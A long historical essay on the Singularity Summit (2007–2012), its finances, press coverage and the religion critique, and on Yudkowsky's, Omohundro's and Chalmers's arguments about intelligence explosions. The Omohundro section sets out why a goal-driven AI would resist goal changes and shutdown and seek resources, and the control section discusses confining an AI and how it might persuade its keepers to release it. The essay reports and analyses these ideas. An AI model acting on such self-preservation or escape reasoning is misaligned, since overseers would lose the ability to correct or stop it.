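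The Summit had offshoots in Melbourne in 2010, 2011 and 2012, and the Australian philosopher David Chalmers was among the speakers. The institute planned to expand such foreign events only if they could make a profit.

Tyler Emerson, who had organised the first summit, stepped down as executive director in early 2009. Michael Vassar became the institute's president that February and hosted the summits of the next few years. Amy Willey, who had joined as an intern in September 2009, was executive producer from 2010 to 2012. Luke Muehlhauser started as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director seven months later. Vassar left in 2012 to co-found a medical advice company, with $500,000 from Peter Thiel.

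### Fewer talks about superintelligence

Superintelligence dominated the programme in 2007 but not in any later year. The counts below are based on the titles on MIRI's list, including debates and on-stage interviews but not welcomes or panels. Any title about the singularity, superhuman minds, Friendly AI or global disaster counts as superintelligence, and this broad definition favours a higher count. Three unclear titles from 2007 are classified using Bailey's article.

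| Year | Talks | Superintelligence, the singularity or their risks | Other AI, including copying the brain | Medicine and human enhancement | Robotics and economics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 19 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2008 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2009 | 27 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 2010 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 2011 | 24 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 2012 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

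In 2007, two thirds of the talks were about superintelligence. Of the 101 talks over the next five years, 16 were about superintelligence and 23 were about medicine, enhancement, robotics and economics. The last column covers everything from quantum computing to the history of violence.

Some titles are hard to classify. Thiel spoke on markets and the singularity in 2007 and 2009, and both talks would also fit under economics. Vernor Vinge's "Who's Afraid of First Movers?" and Stuart Armstrong's talk on AI forecasts, both from 2012, may belong under superintelligence, but adding them would raise that year's total to only three out of fifteen.

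Vassar's interests may explain part of the change. The charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, and its published notes (GiveWell, 2011) describe him as wanting good thinkers to work on important problems "beyond AI". But the biggest drop came in 2008, before he was president. Ticket sales probably mattered too, because someone paying $498 for a weekend expects variety. Myers wrote that Brad Templeton's talk on driverless cars, which included videos, was a crowd favourite in New York.

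### What the summit cost and earned

Most of what is known about the finances comes from *SIAI* (2011), a study of the institute's tax filings by a prospective donor who concluded that he should donate. It reports that the 2007 summit cost $101,577, or roughly $170 per attendee. That year Thiel gave the institute $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, a total of $323,000. The conference was a large expense, but the institute could afford it.

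According to the study, the summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for tickets and accept sponsors. But according to the same study, the institute first had income from its programmes in 2007, and all such income came from the summit, so the 2007 event may not have been entirely free. If all 800 people in New York had paid full price, tickets alone would have brought in almost $400,000. Yet the summit did not make a surplus until 2010. Either the New York weekend cost several times as much as the one in 2007, or many people got in for less.

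The staff told GiveWell that the summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive", and their August 2011 plan still included looking for corporate sponsors. A theft affected the institute's finances more than the conference did. In November 2009 Willey discovered that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803, more than the cost of the 2007 summit. The institute later recovered some of the money through legal action.

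The summit had aims besides profit. According to the plan, it "spreads our core message, raises funds" and sometimes attracts first-rate researchers to the problem. The plan's examples are Chalmers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller, who all spoke at a summit and later produced relevant work. This is some evidence of influence, though the plan does not say whether they would have done the work anyway.

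Some of the institute's other ways of finding people seem to have worked better than the summit. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a website about reasoning and AI, which had over 100,000 visitors a month by 2011. Many participants in the institute's fellowship programme first heard of it there. Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction, and later surveys found that at least four of the major donors of 2013 had discovered the institute through it. The plan called the community around LessWrong "a critical source of funding and talent" and put the summit last of its four priorities.

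Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype and an important donor to the institute, spoke at the summits of 2011 and 2012. He was already matching other people's gifts to the institute in December 2010, ten months before his first talk, so speaking at the summits cannot have prompted his first donation. He may, however, have attended an earlier summit.

### The sale to Singularity University

The institute was already preparing to hand over its courses in rational thinking to a separate organisation so that it could concentrate on research. In *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a LessWrong discussion of the plan, one supporter asked why it did not hand over the summit too. The supporter suspected that some people inside the institute opposed the courses but that nobody there opposed the summit.

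On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the summit from the Singularity Institute, for a price that neither side published. Despite its name, the university, which Ray Kurzweil had co-founded, was a training organisation. It taught business people, scientists and officials about fast-moving technologies on a NASA site in California, and its corporate partners included Google, Nokia and General Electric. The deal also gave the university the "Singularity Institute" brand and the address singularity.org. The institute would take a new name and help to produce the summit in some later years.

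Muehlhauser gave three reasons for the sale. The word "singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the founders chose it for an institute concerned with self-improving AI, and the public now confused the two organisations. The institute also wanted to devote more of its effort to research, and the sale would help pay for it. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he wrote that twelve years of building a movement had produced enough supporters and potential researchers. The institute lacked the money to hire them, so it put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

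This reasoning is easy to accept, because only one talk in fifteen on the programme was about superintelligence. The conference was an expensive way to explain the subject, even if it paid for itself. In November, a month after the last summit, the institute had gathered Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz at its Berkeley office for a week of mathematics on a Friendly AI problem. Before anything was published, the four estimated that their result was worth one to three papers. No summit had aimed to produce results of that kind.

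By selling the summit, the institute gave up its largest public platform just as it decided that it had enough supporters. The new owner, Singularity University, had different interests and planned an expanded summit built around the eight subjects it taught, one of which was "AI and Robotics". Some commentators welcomed the institute's new focus, while others worried that the summit would lose its concern with the long term. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. Michael Anissimov, who had handled its media relations, left the same month.

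### Pets, robots and eternal life

Newspaper readers learned much more about the dangers of superintelligence from some papers than from others. Bailey's 2007 article is the most informative. He explained the three meanings of "singularity" that Yudkowsky had distinguished on stage, and reported Omohundro's argument that a self-improving machine would try to protect itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into competition with people. Bailey was not persuaded by every warning, but he ended by hoping that the institute would build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one.

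*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. It gave considerable space to sceptics, including the science writer John Horgan, and its editor Glenn Zorpette called his introduction "Waiting for the Rapture". In October the summit's organisers put both critics on stage in San Jose to debate Kurzweil.

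Myers's 2009 *Forbes* article mentioned the danger mainly by quoting Vassar, who said that people would be "as powerless as jellyfish" after the singularity. It gave at least as much attention to money, reporting that two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they thought the singularity mattered for long-term investment. Myers also quoted Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, who had not attended and said nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the subject. This is only one student's remark, but it suggests that the summits had so far done little for the subject's academic standing.

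In 2010 *The New York Times* ran a long feature on the movement, mostly about Kurzweil and Singularity University, and an opinion piece by Jaron Lanier. Lanier complained, much as he had in 2004, that engineers had created a new religion. The institute's plan quotes his remark that many influential technologists treated the movement's ideas as "guiding principles, not just amusements", which the institute seems to have taken as a compliment.

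That August a reporter from The Independent went to the opening reception in San Francisco, in an apartment that Thiel had lent for the evening. The resulting article, *Revenge of the nerds*, quotes Vassar as saying that "you and everyone you love" would either die at the hands of robots or live for ever. A reader would have learned that something might go badly wrong, but not why. Ben Goertzel said Kurzweil played down the uncertainty of creating things far more capable than people, and the roboticist David Hanson wanted to make robots lovable so that nobody would pick a fight with them. The article does not mention Yudkowsky, who spoke at the conference, or his argument that a machine could be deadly without being hostile.

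The most prominent article was *TIME*'s cover story, published in February 2011 with the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". MIRI's page misdates it to 2010, the year of the summit it describes. In the article, computers turning on humanity and destroying it was one of several imagined futures. Many people who saw only the cover would have taken the singularity for a forecast about living longer.

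The reporters were not solely to blame for this. In 2010 the summit had six talks on medicine and enhancement and two on superintelligence, and its most famous speaker was Kurzweil, who did promise immortality. The institute gained publicity by sharing a stage with him, but much of it was for his ideas.

### "The Rapture of the Nerds"

Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, told The Independent that "rapture of the nerds", already an old joke about the singularity, was a correct description. The joke refers to the belief of some evangelical Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven before the world's final troubles.

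Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, turned the joke into a serious argument in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books on robotics and AI, mainly those of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both describe people who feel out of place in the world and expect a new one to replace it soon, and that in both the saved leave their mortal bodies for better ones. Moravec and Kurzweil expected to do this by copying minds into machines. Geraci was interested in what such promises do for a field, such as winning it prestige and money, and his comparison does not depend on the forecasts being wrong.

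Later critics extended the comparison with religion from Kurzweil's hopes to Yudkowsky's fears. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion*, a *New York Times* article, Metz (2025) described Lighthaven as a "temple". Lighthaven is a former hotel in Berkeley where rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong, meet. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, found gods, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology industry's beliefs about AI. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres thinks that those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up belong to the same faith and disagree only about the outcome.

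A resemblance does not refute an argument. Whether a machine can repeatedly improve its own design does not depend on whether the people who ask hope to live for ever. The comparison can still give someone who cannot judge the technical case a reason to be suspicious, because many groups have announced that the world was about to change completely, and so far they have been wrong. But this is a reason to ask for evidence, and it no longer applies once there is evidence to examine.

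Zack Davis, a rationalist who has also criticised the community, interviewed Metz about this a week after the article came out (Davis, 2025, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*). He objected to the phrase "near-religious concerns" and to Metz's description, in an audio commentary, of the case for powerful AI as "an argument based on faith". Metz answered that nobody knew how to build such a machine, and that his readers needed to know this when people said it was a year or two away. Davis accepted that nobody knew, but said an uncertain argument from probabilities differs from a leap of faith. He cited measurements by METR, a research group, which at the time showed that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found AI tools slowing programmers down.

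Both of Metz's replies are reasonable, and both are about evidence. If the dispute is about whether a measured trend will continue, "faith" is a poor word for one side of it. Davis also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who put the danger to humanity at more than 50 per cent and had not picked up the idea from rationalist writings. Metz said, correctly, that many equally qualified researchers disagree with Hinton, but that doesn't make Hinton's view religious. A commenter under the interview argued in Metz's favour that most newspaper readers do not regard religion as foolish, so to them "near-religious" may suggest only that a belief is about the end of the world and involves heavy moral demands.

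If people believe in the singularity because they hope it will save them from death, as one version of the charge holds, they should tend to forecast it for near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated forecasts of AI and did not find it. Armstrong presented the results at the 2012 summit. Forecasters of every period tended to say that AI was 15 to 25 years away, whatever their age. The institute later added a warning to its summary that the findings rest on an error in the data, so the study cannot settle the question.

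In a letter eight days after the interview, Davis (2025) asked why Metz was writing a book about Yudkowsky's influence when Kurzweil fits the religious description much better. He noted that hardly anybody had heard of the Singularity Summit since Kurzweil's organisation bought it, whereas people shaped by Yudkowsky's ideas had helped to create the leading AI companies. He explained the difference by saying that Yudkowsky's essays on probability and evidence seemed credible to people with a technical education, and that promises of immortality did not.

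Vassar, who knew both men's work well, disagreed. In a conversation with Metz and Davis that October, he said Kurzweil's forecasts had sounded absurd and then come true, while Yudkowsky had become the bigger name without a similar record. He suspected that warnings of doom attract more attention than correct predictions. If he is right, the religious comparison explains more than Davis allows, because apocalyptic preachers attract attention in the same way. But Vassar was generous to Kurzweil, some of whose forecasts, such as the one about life expectancy, failed badly.

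Yudkowsky shared some of Kurzweil's hopes. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of a book by Adam Becker, points out that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity also include perfect health and immortality. But Kurzweil's followers could rely on the merger of humans and machines, so they had little reason to do safety research. Yudkowsky's followers had an unsolved technical problem for mathematicians and programmers to work on and donors to fund.

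## 2007 to 2012: the arguments about superintelligence made at the summits

Three of the summit talks on superintelligence led to arguments that people still discuss. In San Francisco in 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky separated three claims that people had been treating as one, and Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would behave alike in some dangerous ways. In New York in 2009, the philosopher David Chalmers turned I. J. Good's argument into numbered premises, so that a critic would have to say which one was false.

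### Three claims under one name

In the month of the summit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), then called the Singularity Institute, published a blog post in which Yudkowsky described three "schools" of singularity thought. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky named Ray Kurzweil and John Smart as advocates.
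- **The event horizon.** Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology produces better minds the future will be different in kind. The strong claim, which he attributed to Vernor Vinge, is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting a smarter mind takes an equally smart one.
- **The intelligence explosion.** Intelligence creates technology, so a technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky listed Good and himself here.

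The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. A forecaster might extend Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If the event horizon is real, nobody can know that. If there is an intelligence explosion, the forecast is far too low, because by then the designers will be machines that think at the speed of transistors. The strong claims about the event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict with each other, since anyone who expects a superintelligence to quickly reach the limits of physics is predicting what a mind smarter than their own will do.

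Yudkowsky illustrated the event horizon with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it will move, you have to play as well as it does. But a spectator who can't guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win, so the strong claim that the future after superintelligence is completely unpredictable goes too far. People may be able to foresee what a superior mind will achieve, or what it will need along the way, without foreseeing how it will act.

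The strong claim about an explosion depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement produces a chain of ten in total, on average, and then the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the expected total has no limit. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of this average in 2007.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned the first school's claim at the same summit. According to Bailey, he said that world output had grown by a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, and that life expectancy was not accelerating either. Kurzweil answered that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that output figures leave out improvements in quality. For example, an Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, and thirty years later a far better iMac cost half as much. This is a fair point about output, but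 it does not address life expectancy, which Kurzweil also expected to rise ever faster.

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro's 2007 talk was called "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence". He gave a further version in Memphis on 3 March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and later posted a transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), sets out to refute the idea that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. Take a machine whose only goal is to win at chess:

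1. The machine does whatever it expects to win the most games.
2. It can examine and change its own program. A better program would win more, so it has a reason to improve itself.
3. Inconsistent preferences are wasteful. A machine that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each exchange and end up where it began. A self-improving machine therefore has a reason to tidy its goals into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.
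4. It judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. If it came to prefer painting it would win fewer games, so it resists the change.
5. It wins nothing once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to protect itself.
6. More computers, energy and money would help it to win, as they help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them.

A machine would not need to fear death or be greedy to behave this way. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have them "unless explicitly counteracted". Bailey's report of the 2007 talk lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity (searching for new ways to satisfy the goal). A machine might preserve itself by making backups or by forming alliances with others that would defend it.

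The argument assumes that the machine pursues its goal consistently over time, which excludes a program that answers one question and stops. It also assumes that the machine understands that people can alter it or switch it off, and that it can act to prevent this without setting back its goal too much. A weak machine whose owners would scrap it for disobeying would win more games by obeying them. The drives therefore give a machine a motive to resist, but the danger also depends on how powerful it is compared with the people around it.

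Some goals are exceptions to the claim about "any design". The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Omohundro himself discussed unusual systems that would want to change their own utility functions. These exceptions offer little reassurance, because few developers would try to build such a machine.

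Mark Waser, another AI researcher, took the opposite view in 2008, arguing that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, so highly capable machines would tend towards it. But if the attraction comes from the benefits of cooperating, it is strongest when the parties need each other, so a machine that no longer needed people would have much less to gain from treating them well.

Omohundro's remedy was to teach AIs the highest human values, such as love, compassion and beauty. But by his own fourth step, a machine will defend the values it has, including any its teachers got wrong. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem at the 2007 summit when he asked what values the ancient Greeks would have given an AI. A machine that kept those values would presumably have prevented the abolition of slavery. Josh Hall suggested giving machines something like a conscience, which can extend moral rules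 to new situations. He also wanted their source code open to inspection, since outside audits help restrain corporations. He had admitted in 2000 that nobody knew how to program ethics, and he had not solved that problem by 2007.

The drives outlasted most of the summit's other ideas, partly because Nick Bostrom built on them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers had thought an intelligence explosion was possible since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's laboratory, and had argued for the idea on Australian television in 1996. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) writes that the invitation to speak at the 2009 summit spurred him to think about it further. The Singularity Institute's 2011 plan claimed him as one of the summit's successes, and his own account largely supports this. The summit gave him an occasion to write,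 as VISION-21 had for Vinge, though it did not change his mind. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where academic philosophers were likely to see it.

He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

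1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. These estimates are more cautious than Kurzweil's or Vinge's. Chalmers gave better than even odds of human-level AI by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

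He gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. If they use a method that is easy to improve, they will soon improve it and get AI+. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but Chalmers wrote that "if we have better sex", it does not follow that the babies will be geniuses. Copying a brain more accurately would not make it cleverer either. He thought programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably could be improved in this way.

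For the third premise, he used Good's argument but stated the assumption Good had left out. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. If an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, the AI+ can build a successor that improves on it by at least as much. The successor can do the same, and enough steps lead to AI++. Chalmers called the assumption the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial in the argument. His main evidence was that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. But Turing also built on the work of earlier mathematicians, so the example exaggerates how much came from his intelligence alone.

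### Endless redesigns, with and without an explosion

An example adapted from Chalmers's paper shows how much depends on this thesis. If each redesign doubles the machine's speed and the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds 4, so endlessly many redesigns fit within four years.

The table compares two cases, both of which start with ability at 100 and a first redesign that raises it by 10 per cent. In the first case, every later redesign also adds 10 per cent to the level already reached. In the second, each percentage gain is half the one before: 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5.

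| Redesigns completed | Years elapsed | Ability if every gain is 10% | Ability if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 3 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 100 | just under 4 | about 1.4 million | 121.4 |

The redesigns follow the same timetable in both cases. If the gains stay constant, ability passes every limit before the end of the fourth year, but if each gain is half the previous one, ability levels off about 21 per cent above the start, however many redesigns follow. Which outcome occurs depends on the third premise, because the proportionality thesis holds in the first case and fails in the second.

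The second machine would still be remarkable because it would think enormously fast. Chalmers pointed out that a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the wartime atomic bomb project would be far beyond us, even if none of its individual thoughts were. But the halving timetable is also an assumption, and it requires every part of the work to speed up along with the machine's thinking. If each redesign includes six months of experiments or chip manufacturing that faster thinking cannot shorten, a steady 10 per cent gain per redesign doubles ability about every three and a half years, which is fast growth but without an explosion in the fourth year.

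Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles to a singularity into three kinds. Structural obstacles include the shrinking gains in the table, which he thought were perhaps the most serious of this kind. Correlation obstacles arise if a self-improving ability does little to improve other abilities. A machine might keep getting better at programming, for instance, without getting better at science or diplomacy. The third kind, defeaters, includes circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage, and motives, as when people decide not to build AI+ or an AI+ decides not to build a successor. He considered motives the most likely defeaters.

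### The replies

The journal invited responses and printed 26. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, counted about four as wholehearted in expecting a singularity, about eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholly sceptical. Established academics had mostly avoided the subject, so this was a real gain in attention. But only three of the seven wholly sceptical responses discussed his premises in detail.

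The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest to the central question. He objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit, as in the right-hand column of the table. Chalmers replied that his definitions ruled this out, since each machine in his series had to be better than the last by at least a fixed amount. The reply is logically correct, but McDermott can still deny that such a series of machines will exist, and Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument against this. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it.

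A teacher in an audience at Berkeley tested Good's argument by applying it to teaching. A "superteacher" would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching. Because training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and that the pupils' brains set a limit. The analogy is imperfect because a machine's designer can replace the brain, but it still shows that an argument of Good's form proves nothing without evidence that an improvement in one generation produces a proportional improvement in the next.

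Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Bostrom weakened the argument from evolution, one of the supports for the first premise. Intelligence may be so hard to evolve that it appears on very few planets. Anyone who wonders how hard it was must live on one of those planets, so their own existence is little evidence of the difficulty. Chalmers accepted that such doubts made this argument secondary, and he relied mainly on the argument from simulating the brain.

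Other critics attacked the idea of measuring intelligence. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, though only by comparison with people and mice. Daniel Dennett suspected that any measure people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. He had also restated the argument without the term "intelligence". That version relies on any ability, such as programming, that can be used to create systems with more of the same ability, and on whatever other abilities tend to increase with it.

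In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays by supporters and critics, contributors from the Singularity Institute adopted Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. If two machines steer events towards their goals equally well, the one that uses less time and energy is more intelligent. The definition makes no reference to people and would apply to a very alien mind, but optimisation power is hard to measure across every kind of task. In the same book, the physicist Theodore Modis argued that growth which looks exponential usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve.

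The most sustained attack on the growth assumption came a decade later, in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Thorstad calls the assumption scientifically implausible and argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gave good enough reasons to overcome the case for scepticism.

### Hanson's doubts about a sudden local takeoff

Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about where an intelligence explosion would happen. Both expected AI to bring very fast change, but Yudkowsky thought that one project might improve its AI so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected many organisations to advance together. They argued about this at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, not at a summit. Hanson's 2009 summit talk was about how society identifies experts.

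Hanson reasoned that ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no team produces more than a small share of them. Even the leading team has to buy most of what it uses, and its own discoveries leak out or go on sale. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow far faster than before, and neither had let one village or one factory take over the world. He thought another change of that size might make the economy double in weeks, but that the growth would still be spread across the whole economy.

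Yudkowsky answered that no farm or factory had ever redesigned the minds that ran it. Their central disagreement is whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights, which one team might find first, or on a mass of details that nobody can assemble alone. History favours Hanson, but it includes no case of a mind redesigning itself. Yudkowsky's long paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines the returns from reinvesting intelligence, revisits whether an explosion would be local or distributed, and ends by calling the subject an open problem. He has since come to think that ordinary human work on AI might produce a dangerous leap before self-improvement matters much.

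In his reply to Chalmers, Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops too, so people would eventually reach AI++ anyway. Chalmers calculated that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, which might count as AI+ but falls far short of the gap between a mouse and a human that AI++ requires.

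### Options for control

Chalmers divided safety measures into those that shape the AI itself and those that limit its contact with people. One way to shape it is to build machines that answer questions but have no goals. He thought this might be a useful first step, but that somebody would eventually build machines with goals. Another is to start from copied or enhanced human brains, which would begin with human values, including the bad ones. A third is to give the first machines a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before permitting the next.

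Chalmers was less sure than most people in the field that intelligence and values are independent. He leaned towards David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could want anything, and Bostrom had argued for something similar. Immanuel Kant, however, thought that a fully rational being would also be moral, in which case a superintelligence might be "supermoral". Yudkowsky had relied on something like Kant's view in 1998.

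To limit contact, he suggested developing AI inside a simulated world, but explained why this could not work perfectly. The machine is useless unless people can observe it, and anything they observe can influence them. It might offer to cure diseases in exchange for access, or work out from human writing what would persuade its keepers. He therefore advised people to avoid talking to it and to tell it as little as possible about themselves. Even so, he expected that a machine at the level of AI++ would get out if it wanted to, and recommended the method only for the early stages. Developers have since done nearly the opposite, training language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then letting the public talk to them.

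Among the commentators, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wanted to keep such a machine confined permanently, even if it seemed benign. Chalmers thought somebody would eventually release one, so it should be benign. Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", a modestly superhuman machine that would stop anyone from building a better one until people understood the risks. Chalmers pointed out that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so a more capable AI would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready. Hanson wanted to rely on law and contracts, as older generations do when they pay younger ones to look after them. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer, and noted that legal stability had mattered little when invading societies met indigenous ones.

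Each of these measures takes time or makes the AI less useful, and Chalmers knew that competitors might ignore them. When he discussed the subject at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### What the evidence of 2026 says about the third premise

In 2010 nobody could test whether a better AI is also a better designer of AI. By 2026 AI companies were using their own models for a good deal of their research, and economists had begun to look for the number that Yudkowsky left blank. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress in AI would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. In their basic model this happens if three quantities multiplied together exceed one:

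- **The return to research.** This compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** There is almost no direct evidence about this.
- **The effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI's capabilities.** They put this at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score.

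The product exceeds one if the unknown quantity is more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

To estimate the true figure roughly, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

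On this evidence, the third premise did not hold strongly enough in 2025 and early 2026 for an explosion. The 9 per cent is probably too high, since people tend to overstate how much a tool helps them. But it is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A result below the threshold also does not mean that ability levels off, as it does in the right-hand column of the table. In the paper's model, progress slows if the inputs stop growing but can continue indefinitely, and so far companies have kept increasing the inputs.

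In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, included a test of research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a new model's choices in that test beat those of human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

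Neither figure measures whether each new model makes the next one easier to build. A company can hand over a quarter of its research to AI without that happening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that greater participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a more direct test, called "recursive gain". A system passes if it helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and an intelligence explosion needs one system after another to pass. This is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, in a form that a laboratory could measure.

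There are also signs of the obstacles Chalmers listed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots in an orchard that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest to people. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimising it can at most double its speed. And AI may become very good at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, while improving slowly at everything else, which is Chalmers's correlation obstacle. If software improvements run out, AI could still improve through slower loops. Forethought, a research organisation, describes one in which AI also designs better chips and another in which it builds the factories that make them.

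One motive that Chalmers thought might prevent a singularity was a human wish to stop AI+ by legal, financial or military means. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a more ordinary kind of resistance, local opposition, ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

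## 2006 to 2014: AI researchers' own meetings and the surveys taken at them

In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that gave AI its name. The organisers handed out wireless voting devices and asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never", so about four fifths expected no such machine before 2056. By contrast, Ray Kurzweil was telling audiences that year that machines would pass for human by 2029. The organisers did not publish the answers, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) later included some of them.

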